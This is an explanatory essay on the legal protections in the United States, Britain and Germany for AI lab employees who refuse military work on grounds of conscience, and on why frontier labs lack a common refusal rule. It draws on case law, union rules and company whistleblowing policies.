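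Title VII does not guarantee an exemption even to someone with a protected belief. For decades, employers could refuse an accommodation that involved more than a trivial cost, a test that lower courts had taken from a 1977 Supreme Court decision. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), a case about a postal worker who would not deliver parcels on Sundays, the Supreme Court held that to refuse an accommodation, an employer must instead show that it would result in "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular ...". Courts consider both the size of the business and the practical effects of the accommodation.

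A company with thousands of engineers could usually reassign the targeting work without much expense. The Pentagon's annoyance would not justify refusing the exemption, since the law firm Ogletree Deakins advises that a customer's dislike of an accommodation does not make it an undue hardship. The lab would have a stronger defence if nobody else had both the necessary skills and a security clearance. It could not rely on a guess that many colleagues would ask for the same exemption, because the Code of Federal Regulations expressly rules that out as evidence of hardship.

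If several accommodations are possible without undue hardship, the regulation also requires the employer to offer the one that least disadvantages the employee. The employer should consider changing her assignment or moving her to another job at the same level. It also may not let an applicant's need for accommodation influence the hiring decision, unless it can show that the accommodation would cause undue hardship. A lab that tried to avoid hiring pacifists could therefore face claims from those whose pacifism is religious.

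In 2026 two employees obtained accommodations that let them avoid using AI. One was Erin Maus, a software engineer at a tech entertainment company in North Carolina, according to Futurism. Her religion, Unitarian Universalism, is pluralistic and has no fixed creed. In April she asked for an exemption on environmental and ethical grounds, with help from an employment lawyer and her local minister. Her employer agreed in mid-May, according to a Business Insider article quoted in Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026).

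Maus inspired David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky and a humanist for about 30 years, to seek an exemption from using AI. *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes humanism as a nontheist system centred on human well-being. Durman thought that handing decisions to AI would weaken his ability to pursue humanism's goals. The university had not required him to use AI, but he wanted the exemption before it did, and got it on 25 September. Mollman notes that he may still have to attend meetings about AI and work with colleagues who use it, and that the university may review such arrangements as jobs change.

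Durman's case shows that an employer may accept a belief as religious even if it involves no god. But neither accommodation sets a legal precedent, because both employers agreed without a lawsuit. The law firm FordHarrison has found no appeals court decision on a religious request to avoid AI at work. The closest case is probably that of a coal worker who believed that a biometric hand scanner would give him the biblical "mark of the beast". His employer refused to exempt him, and in 2015 a jury awarded him more than half a million dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026). An appeals court upheld the verdict.

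Maus and Durman also asked for something easier to grant than an exemption from building AI, because they can do their jobs without the tools they object to. Barth told Bloomberg Government that an engineer may be harder to accommodate than someone who uses AI only tangentially. A frontier-lab researcher who objected to AI in general would need an exemption from nearly the whole job, but one who objected only to targeting could do plenty of other work.

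A religious objector could also ask the EEOC for help. The agency filed 11 religious bias lawsuits in the 2025 fiscal year, close to a ten-year high, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC to Ramp Up Religious Bias Suits With Republicans at Helm* (2025).

### Refusing as a group

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It does not cover supervisors or managers, who include some senior researchers. The law firm Stinson warns employers that the act may protect staff who jointly raise concerns about AI in their workplace.

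If several engineers wrote to management asking it not to punish anyone who declined to work on targeting, their letter would be about their own working conditions. A letter urging the company to drop the Pentagon as a customer would be less certain of protection. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may sometimes campaign on issues beyond their own workplace, but that the connection to their interests as employees can become too weak for the campaign to be protected. An engineer who objects alone, and only on her own behalf, is generally not engaged in group action.

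Refusing the work together is riskier than writing a letter. The act protects many strikes in which employees stop work completely and give up their pay, though the employer may be able to hire permanent replacements. It generally does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work but refuse certain tasks. Five engineers who kept improving Gemini but together declined the targeting project could therefore have less protection than if they had walked out. This is a problem for conscientious objectors, who usually want to keep doing their other work.

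Some of the staff Google fired after the 2024 protests have relied on Title VII instead. They allege the company punished them for protesting against its business with Israel and against what they saw as discrimination towards Palestinian, Arab and Muslim workers. In September 2025 a federal judge let that claim continue but dismissed their state-law claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Defend Pro-Palestinian Workers' Retaliation Claim* (2025). The discrimination allegation is important to their case because Title VII protects employees for opposing discrimination at work but not for opposing a contract.

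### What could an American union bargain over?

Once a union represents a group of employees, the employer must bargain with it over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The two sides may discuss other subjects, but neither can insist on them.

Employers usually don't have to bargain over which customers they serve. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a dispute over fees and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, only over the effects on its employees. By the same reasoning, an American lab could probably refuse to bargain over whether to sell to the Pentagon.

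A union would have a better argument for bargaining over who must do the resulting work and what happens to those who decline, because assignments, transfers and discipline directly affect working conditions. An employer might reply that a broad right to refuse was an attempt to control its choice of customers. A clause that let the company assign the work to other staff would be easier to defend.

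Such a clause has partial models. Stinson reports that some unions have negotiated contracts requiring employers to bargain over the introduction of AI at work. The Code of Federal Regulations also allows unions and employers to agree on voluntary swaps for religious objectors, which they could extend to secular objectors. But even with a duty to bargain, a lab could discuss the clause in good faith and still reject it.

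## What protection do Britain and Germany give?

British law protects a wider range of moral and political beliefs than American law does, and most British employers need a fair reason to dismiss long-serving staff. Neither protection normally lets an employee refuse a lawful task. German law comes closer to what the DeepMind campaigners want, because a German employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when assigning work.

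### Which instructions can a British employee refuse?

Every British employee has an implied contractual duty to obey lawful and reasonable instructions. If a manager at DeepMind's London office told an engineer to adapt Gemini for an army, and her contract covered that kind of work, she would normally have to do it or face discipline. But one refusal does not always justify dismissal without notice, because courts since *Laws v London Chronicle* (1959) have asked whether the disobedience amounted to rejecting the contract altogether.

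An employee may refuse to help an employer break the law or deceive people. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a driver won an unfair dismissal claim after he refused to accept a manager's alterations to the company's fuel records.

Parliament has also protected some refusals on safety grounds. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect themselves or others from a danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and the judges held that "others" includes the public. An AI researcher might be able to rely on this protection if she refused to release a model with a flaw that criminals were about to exploit. It would rarely help someone who feared that an army might misuse a model one day, because the danger would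 not be imminent.

Otherwise, an engineer dismissed for refusing would have to bring an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. She currently needs two years' service, but under the Employment Rights Act 2025 this is due to fall to six months in January 2027. The tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her, not whether the tribunal itself would have. She would have a better chance if Google had ignored an easy way to transfer her. Successful claimants usually get compensation rather than their old job back.

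### Which beliefs does the Equality Act protect?

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination because of religion or belief, explicitly including philosophical beliefs. A secular objector in Britain therefore doesn't have to argue that her ethics work like a religion, as she would under Title VII. The protection applies from the first day of a job and covers applicants, so a lab can't lawfully reject someone just for being a pacifist.

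The usual test for a philosophical belief comes from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a case about a property company's head of sustainability who believed that people have a moral duty to prevent climate change. The belief has to meet five criteria:

- The person genuinely holds it.
- It is more than an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It concerns a weighty and substantial part of human life and behaviour.
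- It is reasonably cogent, serious, cohesive and important.
- It deserves respect in a democratic society, and is compatible with human dignity and other people's fundamental rights.

The second criterion comes from an earlier case, in which Andrew McClintock, a magistrate, asked to be excused from hearings where he might have to place a child with a same-sex couple. He said there was too little evidence about how such children fared. The judges treated this as an opinion about the state of the research, which new studies might change, and ruled against him.

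An engineer who refuses targeting work because today's models make too many mistakes could run into the same problem, since her employer can say that she has an opinion about current technology. She has a much better claim to a protected belief if she thinks a machine should never decide whom to kill, however accurate it is.

The leading recent ruling on political beliefs is the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026). Miller, a professor of political sociology, believes that political Zionism is inherently racist, imperialist and colonial, and that people should oppose it. The university dismissed him in 2021 over a speech, a comment to a newspaper and an email to a student journalist. In them, he expressed this belief and attacked Jewish student societies as part of an Israel lobby.

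The university argued that political beliefs fall outside the Equality Act, but its barrister conceded at the hearing that some could qualify. The appeal judges saw no good reason to exclude Miller's. They said a protected belief can concern a single cause and need only affect one important aspect of someone's life. It can also draw on research if it is more than a provisional conclusion.

This helps people who object to a particular customer. An American engineer who opposes one war on political grounds probably has no protected belief. A British engineer might have one if she believes that arming a certain state is wrong and this belief is important in her life. She would still have to show that it was more than a view about the latest news.

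Miller won because the university had punished him partly for expressing his belief in a way to which the university had no legitimate objection. The original tribunal thought his separate remarks about students were blameworthy enough to justify a warning, and halved his awards for unfair dismissal because of them. The appeal judges left both conclusions in place in August 2026.

According to a case summary by Brick Court Chambers (2026), where one of Miller's barristers practises, the judgment confirms that employees may have protection when they express controversial political beliefs at work. That is a fair reading, but the case was about speech, and Miller had not refused to teach a class or carry out any other duty.

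### Why doesn't a protected belief excuse someone from a task?

An employer discriminates directly if it treats someone worse because of a protected belief. If Google dismissed an engineer for being a pacifist, she would have a strong claim. But if it dismissed her for declining an assignment, it would argue that it would have dismissed anyone who declined, including someone who found the work boring.

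British courts accepted that argument in the case of Lillian Ladele, a registrar in the London borough of Islington. When civil partnerships for same-sex couples became legal in 2005, the council made all its registrars responsible for them. Ladele refused because of her Christian beliefs and swapped duties with colleagues until two of them complained. In 2009 the Court of Appeal held that the council had disciplined her for refusing to do her job, not for her religion.

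Ladele also claimed indirect discrimination. This occurs when an employer's rule applies to everyone but disadvantages people with a particular belief, and the employer cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The rule that all registrars must conduct civil partnerships did disadvantage Christians like Ladele. But the court thought the council's commitment to treating same-sex couples equally justified the rule, even though other registrars could have covered for her. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the outcome in 2013.

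A Google engineer could try to distinguish her case from Ladele's. Islington was protecting the public from discrimination, while Google would mostly be protecting its freedom to assign staff as it likes. When an employer penalises the way someone has acted on a belief, tribunals also ask, among other things, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved the employer's aim, a test restated in the Miller judgment. Moving the engineer to another team might be such a measure. No British court appears to have applied this reasoning to a refusal at an AI lab, so her chances are hard to predict.

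The researcher would also have to show that she refused because of her belief. A market support assistant at the fashion company Mulberry refused to sign a contract giving it rights over her work, and later said she had a philosophical belief that creators should own their work. She lost in the Court of Appeal in 2019, partly because her real worry had been that the wording might cover her private projects. Her indirect discrimination claim also required a disadvantage to a group, and she seemed to be the only person with this belief. Objectors to military work should find others who share their views more easily.

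The Equality Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff but has no equivalent duty for religion or belief. In this respect British objectors are worse off than religious Americans, whose employers must accommodate them unless doing so would cause undue hardship. An engineer in London must show that Google discriminated against her, and whether it could easily have moved her to other work matters only as part of that argument.

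### The DeepMind engineer's tribunal claim

In May 2026 a former DeepMind engineer's legal claim against Google became public. The engineer, who has not been named, is relying partly on a belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the engineer, says in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* that the engineer used emails, internal forums and flyers to question Google's services to the Israeli military. The engineer also helped organise a petition, signed by several hundred colleagues, to restore the company's pledge against weapons and surveillance work.

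The engineer says human resources staff strongly discouraged such criticism at meetings, and that Google dismissed them after they distributed more flyers and posters. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, but Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* puts it in September. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the engineer's account "does not accurately reflect the facts". The spokesperson declined to give details but said Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively within its policies.

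The claim has three legal grounds:

- **Unfair dismissal.** Google would have to show that it had a fair reason and acted reasonably.
- **Discrimination because of belief.** The belief about war crimes looks likely to meet the Grainger criteria, especially after Miller. Google could still argue that it objected to how the engineer campaigned.
- **Whistleblowing.** The engineer says they were warning managers and colleagues that Google was failing in a legal obligation to prevent genocide.

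The whistleblowing argument may be difficult because the Genocide Convention places its duty to prevent genocide on states. But a British whistleblower can be protected even if they are mistaken about the law. They must reasonably believe that the information they disclose tends to show a breach and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The breach can be abroad. Emails to managers probably fit the statute better than flyers for colleagues.

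Neither Foxglove nor Computer Weekly gives a hearing date, and no tribunal had tested either side's account when the claim was announced. A win for the engineer would make it safer for DeepMind staff to protest, but it might not help anyone who wants to refuse work. The published claim is about what the engineer said and circulated, and it does not mention a refused assignment.

### What would Google have to bargain over?

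The campaigners hope a collective agreement will give them protection that employment law does not, but staff told Steinhorn that DeepMind considers their choice of projects to be outside union bargaining.

DeepMind is largely right about what the law can force it to discuss. If the Central Arbitration Committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits compulsory bargaining to "pay, hours and holidays". Google described the unions' request in almost the same words when it declined voluntary recognition.

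But the act lets the two sides add other subjects by agreement. Google could agree to negotiate about who does military work, or even whether to sell to the military. The union could offer something in return, such as a smaller pay demand, but it could not make Google accept. Even on pay, an employer only has to negotiate, not agree.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 makes union recognition easier to win but does not add to the three compulsory bargaining subjects. Previously, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the staff it wanted to represent. The act abolishes the 40% requirement. This could matter a lot at DeepMind, where organisers hope for a turnout of just over half. In a group of 1,200, if 620 people voted and 320 said yes, the union would have lost under the old rule because it needed 480 votes.

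A clause in a collective agreement would also need careful drafting. British law presumes that such agreements are not legally binding between the union and the employer unless they say otherwise in writing. An engineer could enforce the clause only if it became part of her employment contract. This usually happens because the contract refers to the collective agreement.

An employee facing a disciplinary hearing can bring a trade union official even if the employer does not recognise the union. A CWU representative could therefore accompany a Google engineer who faced discipline for refusing project work.

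### Can staff strike over military work?

A British union can call a strike even if the employer doesn't recognise it, but it must hold a ballot and give the employer notice, and the strike must concern a trade dispute. The 1992 act defines this as a dispute relating "wholly or mainly" to listed employment matters, which include terms and conditions, the allocation of work and discipline, but not the employer's choice of customers.

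In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union opposed to apartheid threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup Final to South Africa. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the union was objecting to the broadcast, not to its members' terms of employment. Lord Denning suggested, however, that there might have been a trade dispute if the union had asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

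Denning's hypothetical clause is close to a right to refuse. By the same reasoning, DeepMind staff would have a stronger legal case striking for a clause about their own duties than striking to end the Pentagon contract. A later House of Lords case, *P v NASUWT* (2003), also helps them. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil, and the judges held that a dispute about whether the teachers had to follow the head teacher's instruction concerned their terms and conditions.

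However, in *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms by demanding that the employer write the union's wishes into contracts. Later that year, Parliament narrowed the definition to disputes "wholly or mainly" about the listed matters. Google's lawyers would point to the campaigners' letter, which asks for an end to Israeli and US military use as well as the right to refuse. If a judge decided that the strike was mainly about Google's customers, the union could face an injunction and a claim for damages.

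Staff could also take action short of a strike, such as jointly refusing military assignments while doing the rest of their work. British law treats this much like a strike if the union has balloted for it, whereas American law generally leaves partial strikers unprotected. Staff in Britain can still lose pay for it. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), housing officers refused to answer enquiries from councillors but did all their other work. The council had warned them that it would not accept partial performance, and the Court of Appeal let it withhold all their pay for the period.

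British employers generally may not dismiss people for taking part in properly organised industrial action. This protection used to be guaranteed for only 12 weeks, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 removes that limit. It covers only collective action, so it does not protect a researcher who objects alone.

### The German researchers who refused to work on a drug

German courts have dealt directly with conscientious refusal by corporate researchers. In the 1980s, doctors in a pharmaceutical company's research department refused to help develop a substance that suppressed nausea and vomiting. It could help cancer patients, who often suffer both during treatment. But according to a company document, the market would be larger if the drug could also treat radiation sickness, including after a nuclear war.

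The doctors feared that armies would give the drug to soldiers exposed to radiation so they could keep fighting, and that this might make nuclear war seem easier to wage. They refused to take part in the research, and the company dismissed them. The case reached the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, which ruled on 24 May 1989 (case 2 AZR 285/88).

The court held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience, even if the contract covers the work. It used a subjective test. The employee must explain why this particular task causes a serious moral conflict. Judges can examine whether the conflict is real, but they may not reject the objection because they find the employee's moral reasoning weak or the feared outcome unlikely. The company therefore could not win just by showing that the drug was meant for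 patients or that nuclear war was improbable.

The employer's interests matter too. In a 1984 case about a printer who refused to work on advertising for books that he thought glorified war, the same court had identified three main considerations:

- whether the employee should have expected such a conflict when taking the job
- whether the employer needed this particular person to do the work
- whether similar conflicts were likely to keep arising

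If these considerations favour the employee, the company has to look for other work for them. If there was none, the 1989 court still allowed dismissal, but for inability to do the job rather than for misconduct. The court overturned the lower court's ruling for the company and sent the case back to it to reconsider whether the company could have employed the objectors elsewhere.

At AI labs, this would help some researchers much more than others. A company the size of Google could usually find another project for an objector, while a start-up with one model and one military customer might not. A researcher hired while the lab had a pledge against weapons work could say that she had no reason to expect such work, but someone who joined a defence team would find that much harder to argue.

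### Conscience in today's German code

The rule now falls under section 106 of the *Gewerbeordnung*, the German trade code. That section lets employers decide the content, place and time of work within the contract, but only at their "reasonable discretion". Courts interpret that phrase in light of the constitution, which guarantees freedom of conscience.

In 2011 the Federal Labour Court applied section 106 to the case of a Muslim department store worker who had refused to stock drinks because his religion forbade him to help distribute alcohol. According to the law firm GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal*, the store dismissed him in 2008 and a regional court upheld the dismissal. The official headnote, *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), states that an employer who insists on the work despite a serious conflict of faith may be exceeding its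 discretion. The judges sent this case back as well, because the lower court had not established whether the store had other suitable work for him.

The right can be weaker in practice than it sounds. In a 1994 article, *Restriktive Auslegungen des Rechts auf Gewissensfreiheit* ("Restrictive interpretations of the right to freedom of conscience"), Dieter Witschen observed that German courts seldom applied the constitutional guarantee outside military service cases. A May 2026 ruling shows that an objector can satisfy the subjective test and still lose.

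Munich's public transport company had covered one of its trams in camouflage colours and a recruitment slogan for the German armed forces. A driver who had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993 told managers in advance that he could not drive it. They refused to exempt him. When he was given the tram in May 2025, he radioed the dispatcher, who arranged a swap at the end of the line. The company later sent him a formal admonition.

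In *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), the Munich Labour Court accepted that driving a tram with advertising for the German army caused a pacifist employee a real conflict of conscience. It weighed this conflict against the company's freedom to run its business and ruled that he had to drive the tram. The judges thought the core of his pacifism was the refusal to bear arms, and that advertising for the army was only at its edge. He had also been assigned the tram just once in about 21 months.

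The judges agreed that the company could easily have accommodated one driver, but reasoned that it would then have to offer the same treatment to all of its roughly 5,000 employees. Two other drivers already objected to the tram, and more people might refuse to drive or repair vehicles because of the advertising on them. In the United States, an employer could not rely on that kind of prediction to refuse a religious accommodation. The driver's appeal is pending.

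The Munich judges decided for themselves how far the task was from what the driver most objected to, though they did not question his conscience. An engineer told to build targeting software every day would have a much stronger case than the driver, but one who occasionally fixed a bug in a general-purpose model that the army also used might do no better than he did.

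## Why do frontier labs have no common rule on refusal?

No frontier lab appears to have published a general right to refuse work on grounds of conscience. Their published policies mostly protect employees who report a problem, while those who would rather not do the work have to hope for an informal transfer. This is probably mainly because no legislature has required labs to offer more, and AI staff seldom asked for it until recently.

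### What do the published policies protect?

OpenAI comes closest to protecting refusal. Its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) forbids retaliation against anyone for "refusing to participate in misconduct", which mainly means breaking the law, regulations or the company's own policies. The clause would therefore protect an engineer who refused an instruction to bypass a security control, but not one who refused to work on a lawful Pentagon project that OpenAI had approved.

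The policy treats worries about AI safety separately. Staff may report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can take the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. The policy does not excuse the employee from working on the model in the meantime.

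OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the company made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". But a conscientious objector may accept that the debate was fair and still believe the work is immoral.

Google bars retaliation against workers who report a possible violation of its code of conduct, its policies or the law, or who take part in an investigation. Meta (2026) similarly protects people who raise concerns in good faith, and tells managers to make staff feel able to bring up "ethical dilemmas". Neither company's anti-retaliation clause mentions declining an assignment.

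OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and in December 2025 Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to do so, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Anthropic's published policy covers suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that Anthropic dealt with other misconduct in policies it had not yet made public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels, all for reporting safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses, a forum for suggestions, and an anonymous line for breaches of the framework.

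Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to decline tasks as a conscientious objector, but the company does not appear to have published a similar permission for its staff. Anthropic released the constitution in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). The two cases are not quite alike, because the constitution sets out how Anthropic wants a model to behave and gives nobody an enforceable right, which an employee would need.

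Some labs may have rules on refusal that outsiders can't see. In July 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees. Google keeps its employee handbook on an internal site. A private rule on refusal seems unlikely at DeepMind, though, because staff there have campaigned for a right to refuse, which they would hardly do if their handbook already gave them one.

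Even a published right might not be enforceable. AIWI warns that internal policies create legal rights only if they are explicitly written to do so, and that American technology companies usually add at-will disclaimers that preserve management's discretion.

Google dismissed three employees, Waldman, Rivers and Duke, who had petitioned in 2019 against its cloud computing work for US Customs and Border Protection. *Google employees sue dont be evil policy* (2021) describes their lawsuit, in which they argued that they had signed contracts containing the "don't be evil" rule and had followed it. Because that wording is so vague, a researcher who wanted to refuse a project would be much safer with a contract that specified which work she could decline and what would happen if she did.

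### What happened when staff objected in 2018?

In early 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates sensitive computers from outside networks. Google needed it to compete for some military contracts. Management postponed the feature.

That October, Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract (Belfield, *Activism by the AI Community*, 2020). Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

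The engineers delayed Google's military work but did not stop it. Google later developed air-gapped cloud products, and under the 2026 agreement the Pentagon can use Gemini on classified networks. Nine engineers with relevant skills refused together, so the episode is weak evidence of how Google would treat one person with an unusual objection.

Microsoft made a more general offer in October 2018. Its president, Brad Smith, said in a blog post defending the company's military business that Microsoft would support employees who wanted to move to a different project or team. This is close to what most objectors want. But a promise in a blog post is hard to enforce, and Smith did not say what would happen if no other team had a vacancy.

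The offer also depended on employees knowing what they were working on. A month later, Microsoft won a US Army contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers. In February 2019, employees who wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract complained that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the contract existed, believing it would help people design buildings and cars. Leaving the team, which they could do, would not undo that work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the contract, and the company kept the project until the defence firm Anduril took it over in 2025.

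Large companies may still deal with objectors most often by quietly transferring them, but this leaves no rule for the next person to use.

### Contract terms that discourage objection

Some labs have made it risky for employees to explain their objections in public. When Sofia Liguori and another DeepMind researcher resigned over military work in October 2026, UK colleagues checked their own contracts for the lifetime ban on criticism that Liguori had revealed, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, Wilkins reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

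The ban worried Liguori more than dismissal did. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that a lawsuit from a company that size was a different kind of risk.

In early November, Google relaxed the terms for new employees, and an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticised it after leaving. Existing contracts did not initially change. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that staff wanted the wording removed because they were still unsure what they could say, despite executives' assurances. By 1 December, DeepMind was considering amending existing contracts too.

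As Breese describes it, the assurance covers only people who have left. It makes resigning in protest safer, but doesn't help a researcher who refuses a project, keeps her job and wants to explain why. British law gives her some protection, because a contract cannot prevent disclosures protected by whistleblowing law. However, publicly calling a lawful military contract immoral is usually an expression of opinion, not a protected disclosure.

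OpenAI had a harsher arrangement until 2024. Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees. It banned them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

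After its exit terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Quartz, it also promised to drop the ban on criticising the company from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. According to AIWI, Anthropic removed similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

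Whistleblowers then complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley (2024), who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to the company's chief executive about the agreements.

According to Steinhorn, Liguori looked into other frontier labs' contracts and found no ban on criticism as restrictive as DeepMind's. Such bans can't be the main reason that labs have no common rule on refusal, since OpenAI and Anthropic dropped theirs without adopting a rule. But the bans may still have slowed the development of one, because other people can learn little from cases that researchers aren't allowed to describe. In medicine, hospitals and courts worked out the rules on refusal through decades of public disputes.

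### Which explanations survive a comparison?

People have suggested several reasons why AI labs lack a common rule on refusal. A reason can't explain this by itself if it also applies to a profession that does protect refusal.

| Possible explanation | Is it also true of medicine or law? |
|---|---|
| There is no licence or professional body | No, both professions have them |
| The law does not require employers to excuse objectors | Not in medicine, where statutes protect some refusals, but mostly true for junior lawyers |
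| Few workers belong to a union | Yes, for most American doctors and lawyers |
| Workers are well paid and can easily leave | Often, especially in commercial law firms |
| Workers do not know what their work is for | Rarely, since doctors and lawyers usually know what they are helping someone do |
| Employers are in a hurry | Yes, in both |
| A central body reviews ethical questions | Yes, in many hospitals |

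Medicine is the more useful comparison, since junior lawyers also depend on their employer's goodwill.

A licence is neither enough to create a right to refuse nor necessary for one, which weakens the argument about licences. Associates in law firms have a licence and a professional body, yet neither gives them a personal right to refuse a client their firm has accepted. The British Abortion Act protects the right to refuse for anyone asked to take part in the treatment, whether or not they have a licence.

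A professional body could still help by giving objectors a shared standard to cite and by making ethics part of researchers' training. Many AI researchers come from mathematics. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (Chiodo, 2026) reports that mathematics lecturers have seldom taught ethics. Chiodo started a course on the subject at the University of Cambridge in 2016, after colleagues showed almost no interest in a seminar series. The course is still optional, and a student society hosts it. A researcher with that background may never have discussed how to refuse an instruction before receiving one she objects to.

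### The law and the staff's own demands

The best explanation is that labs have no legal duty to allow refusal. Medical staff have a right to refuse mainly because legislators created one, and legislators have not done the same for AI researchers.

The law also influences AI companies' policies on reporting concerns. Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 specifically require whistleblower protections. OpenAI's policy refers staff to the California attorney general's hotline and has an appendix that adjusts their rights by country. In the European Union, for example, it extends protection to job applicants and shareholders where the law requires. If legislators required a procedure for conscientious objection, OpenAI would presumably add that too.

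The law can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI first published its policy after the dispute over its exit agreements and before SB 53 existed. Bad publicity can evidently lead a lab to do more than the law requires. But the most prominent staff campaigns pressed companies for changes other than a rule on refusal.

The 2018 letter against Project Maven asked Google for a policy that it would never build "warfare technology", as Eaves reported in *Tech workers revolt* (2018). Later that year, two employees who opposed a censored search engine for China wrote that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" (quoted by Belfield). They wanted better company-wide safeguards, which a personal right to refuse would not have provided.

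In 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs signed the "Right to Warn" letter. TechRepublic lists the letter's four demands, all of which are about speaking up: an end to bans on criticism, an anonymous channel for concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation against whistleblowers.

Google's staff could win changes to their employment terms when they asked for them. In November 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept their disputes with Google out of court. Google might not have granted a right to refuse project work, which could interfere with its contracts in a way that ending forced arbitration does not. But the walkout's success suggests that a lack of demand was part of the reason staff had no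 such right.

Google's old weapons pledge may also have reduced demand, because staff had less need for a personal exemption while it was in force.

### Unions, pay and the option of leaving

In the United States, 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other industries, according to figures Steinhorn cites. She partly attributes this to high pay and stock options, a practice she traces to Hewlett-Packard in the late 1930s. Low membership helps explain why AI staff, who lack a conscience statute, have not negotiated a contract clause instead. It doesn't explain the difference from medicine, because doctors' conscience rights came from statutes.

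Belfield argues that AI researchers have considerable bargaining power even without a union, because companies compete for a small number of them. Researchers have usually used that power to make individual deals. A researcher who dislikes a project can ask for a transfer or take another well-paid job, and has little need for a rule that would also protect less sought-after colleagues. Before Google changed its policy, Hassabis recommended changing jobs, saying in an interview Belfield quotes that the best thing AI researchers could do was "vote with their feet".

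Leaving DeepMind is harder than that advice implies. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that its UK contracts often barred people working on projects such as Gemini from joining a competitor for six months, and could bar senior researchers for a year. Some received full pay while they waited. Google called its contracts standard for the market. California bans such clauses, so a researcher there could move to a rival immediately. This difference may be one reason the demand for a right to refuse came from London, although British staff also have an easier legal route to union recognition.

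Employee shares can discourage both leaving and objecting. Someone who resigns before their shares vest may lose a large sum, and someone who stays profits if the company wins the contract they object to. But partners in law firms also profit from clients they dislike, so a financial interest doesn't by itself prevent a profession from recognising objections.

### Secrecy, speed and central review

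Secrecy makes a right to refuse hard to use. Liguori told Breese that she knew nothing about Project Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in 2023, although Google had signed the contract two years earlier. The public learnt which AI tools Google offered Israeli ministries only in 2022, when someone leaked training materials to The Intercept. Classified projects are even harder to assess, because staff without a security clearance can't find out what the customer is doing, whereas doctors bound by confidentiality still know which operation they are performing.

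This may explain why few researchers have asked to refuse particular projects. It doesn't explain why labs have not granted the right anyway, since a right that hardly anyone could use would burden them very little.

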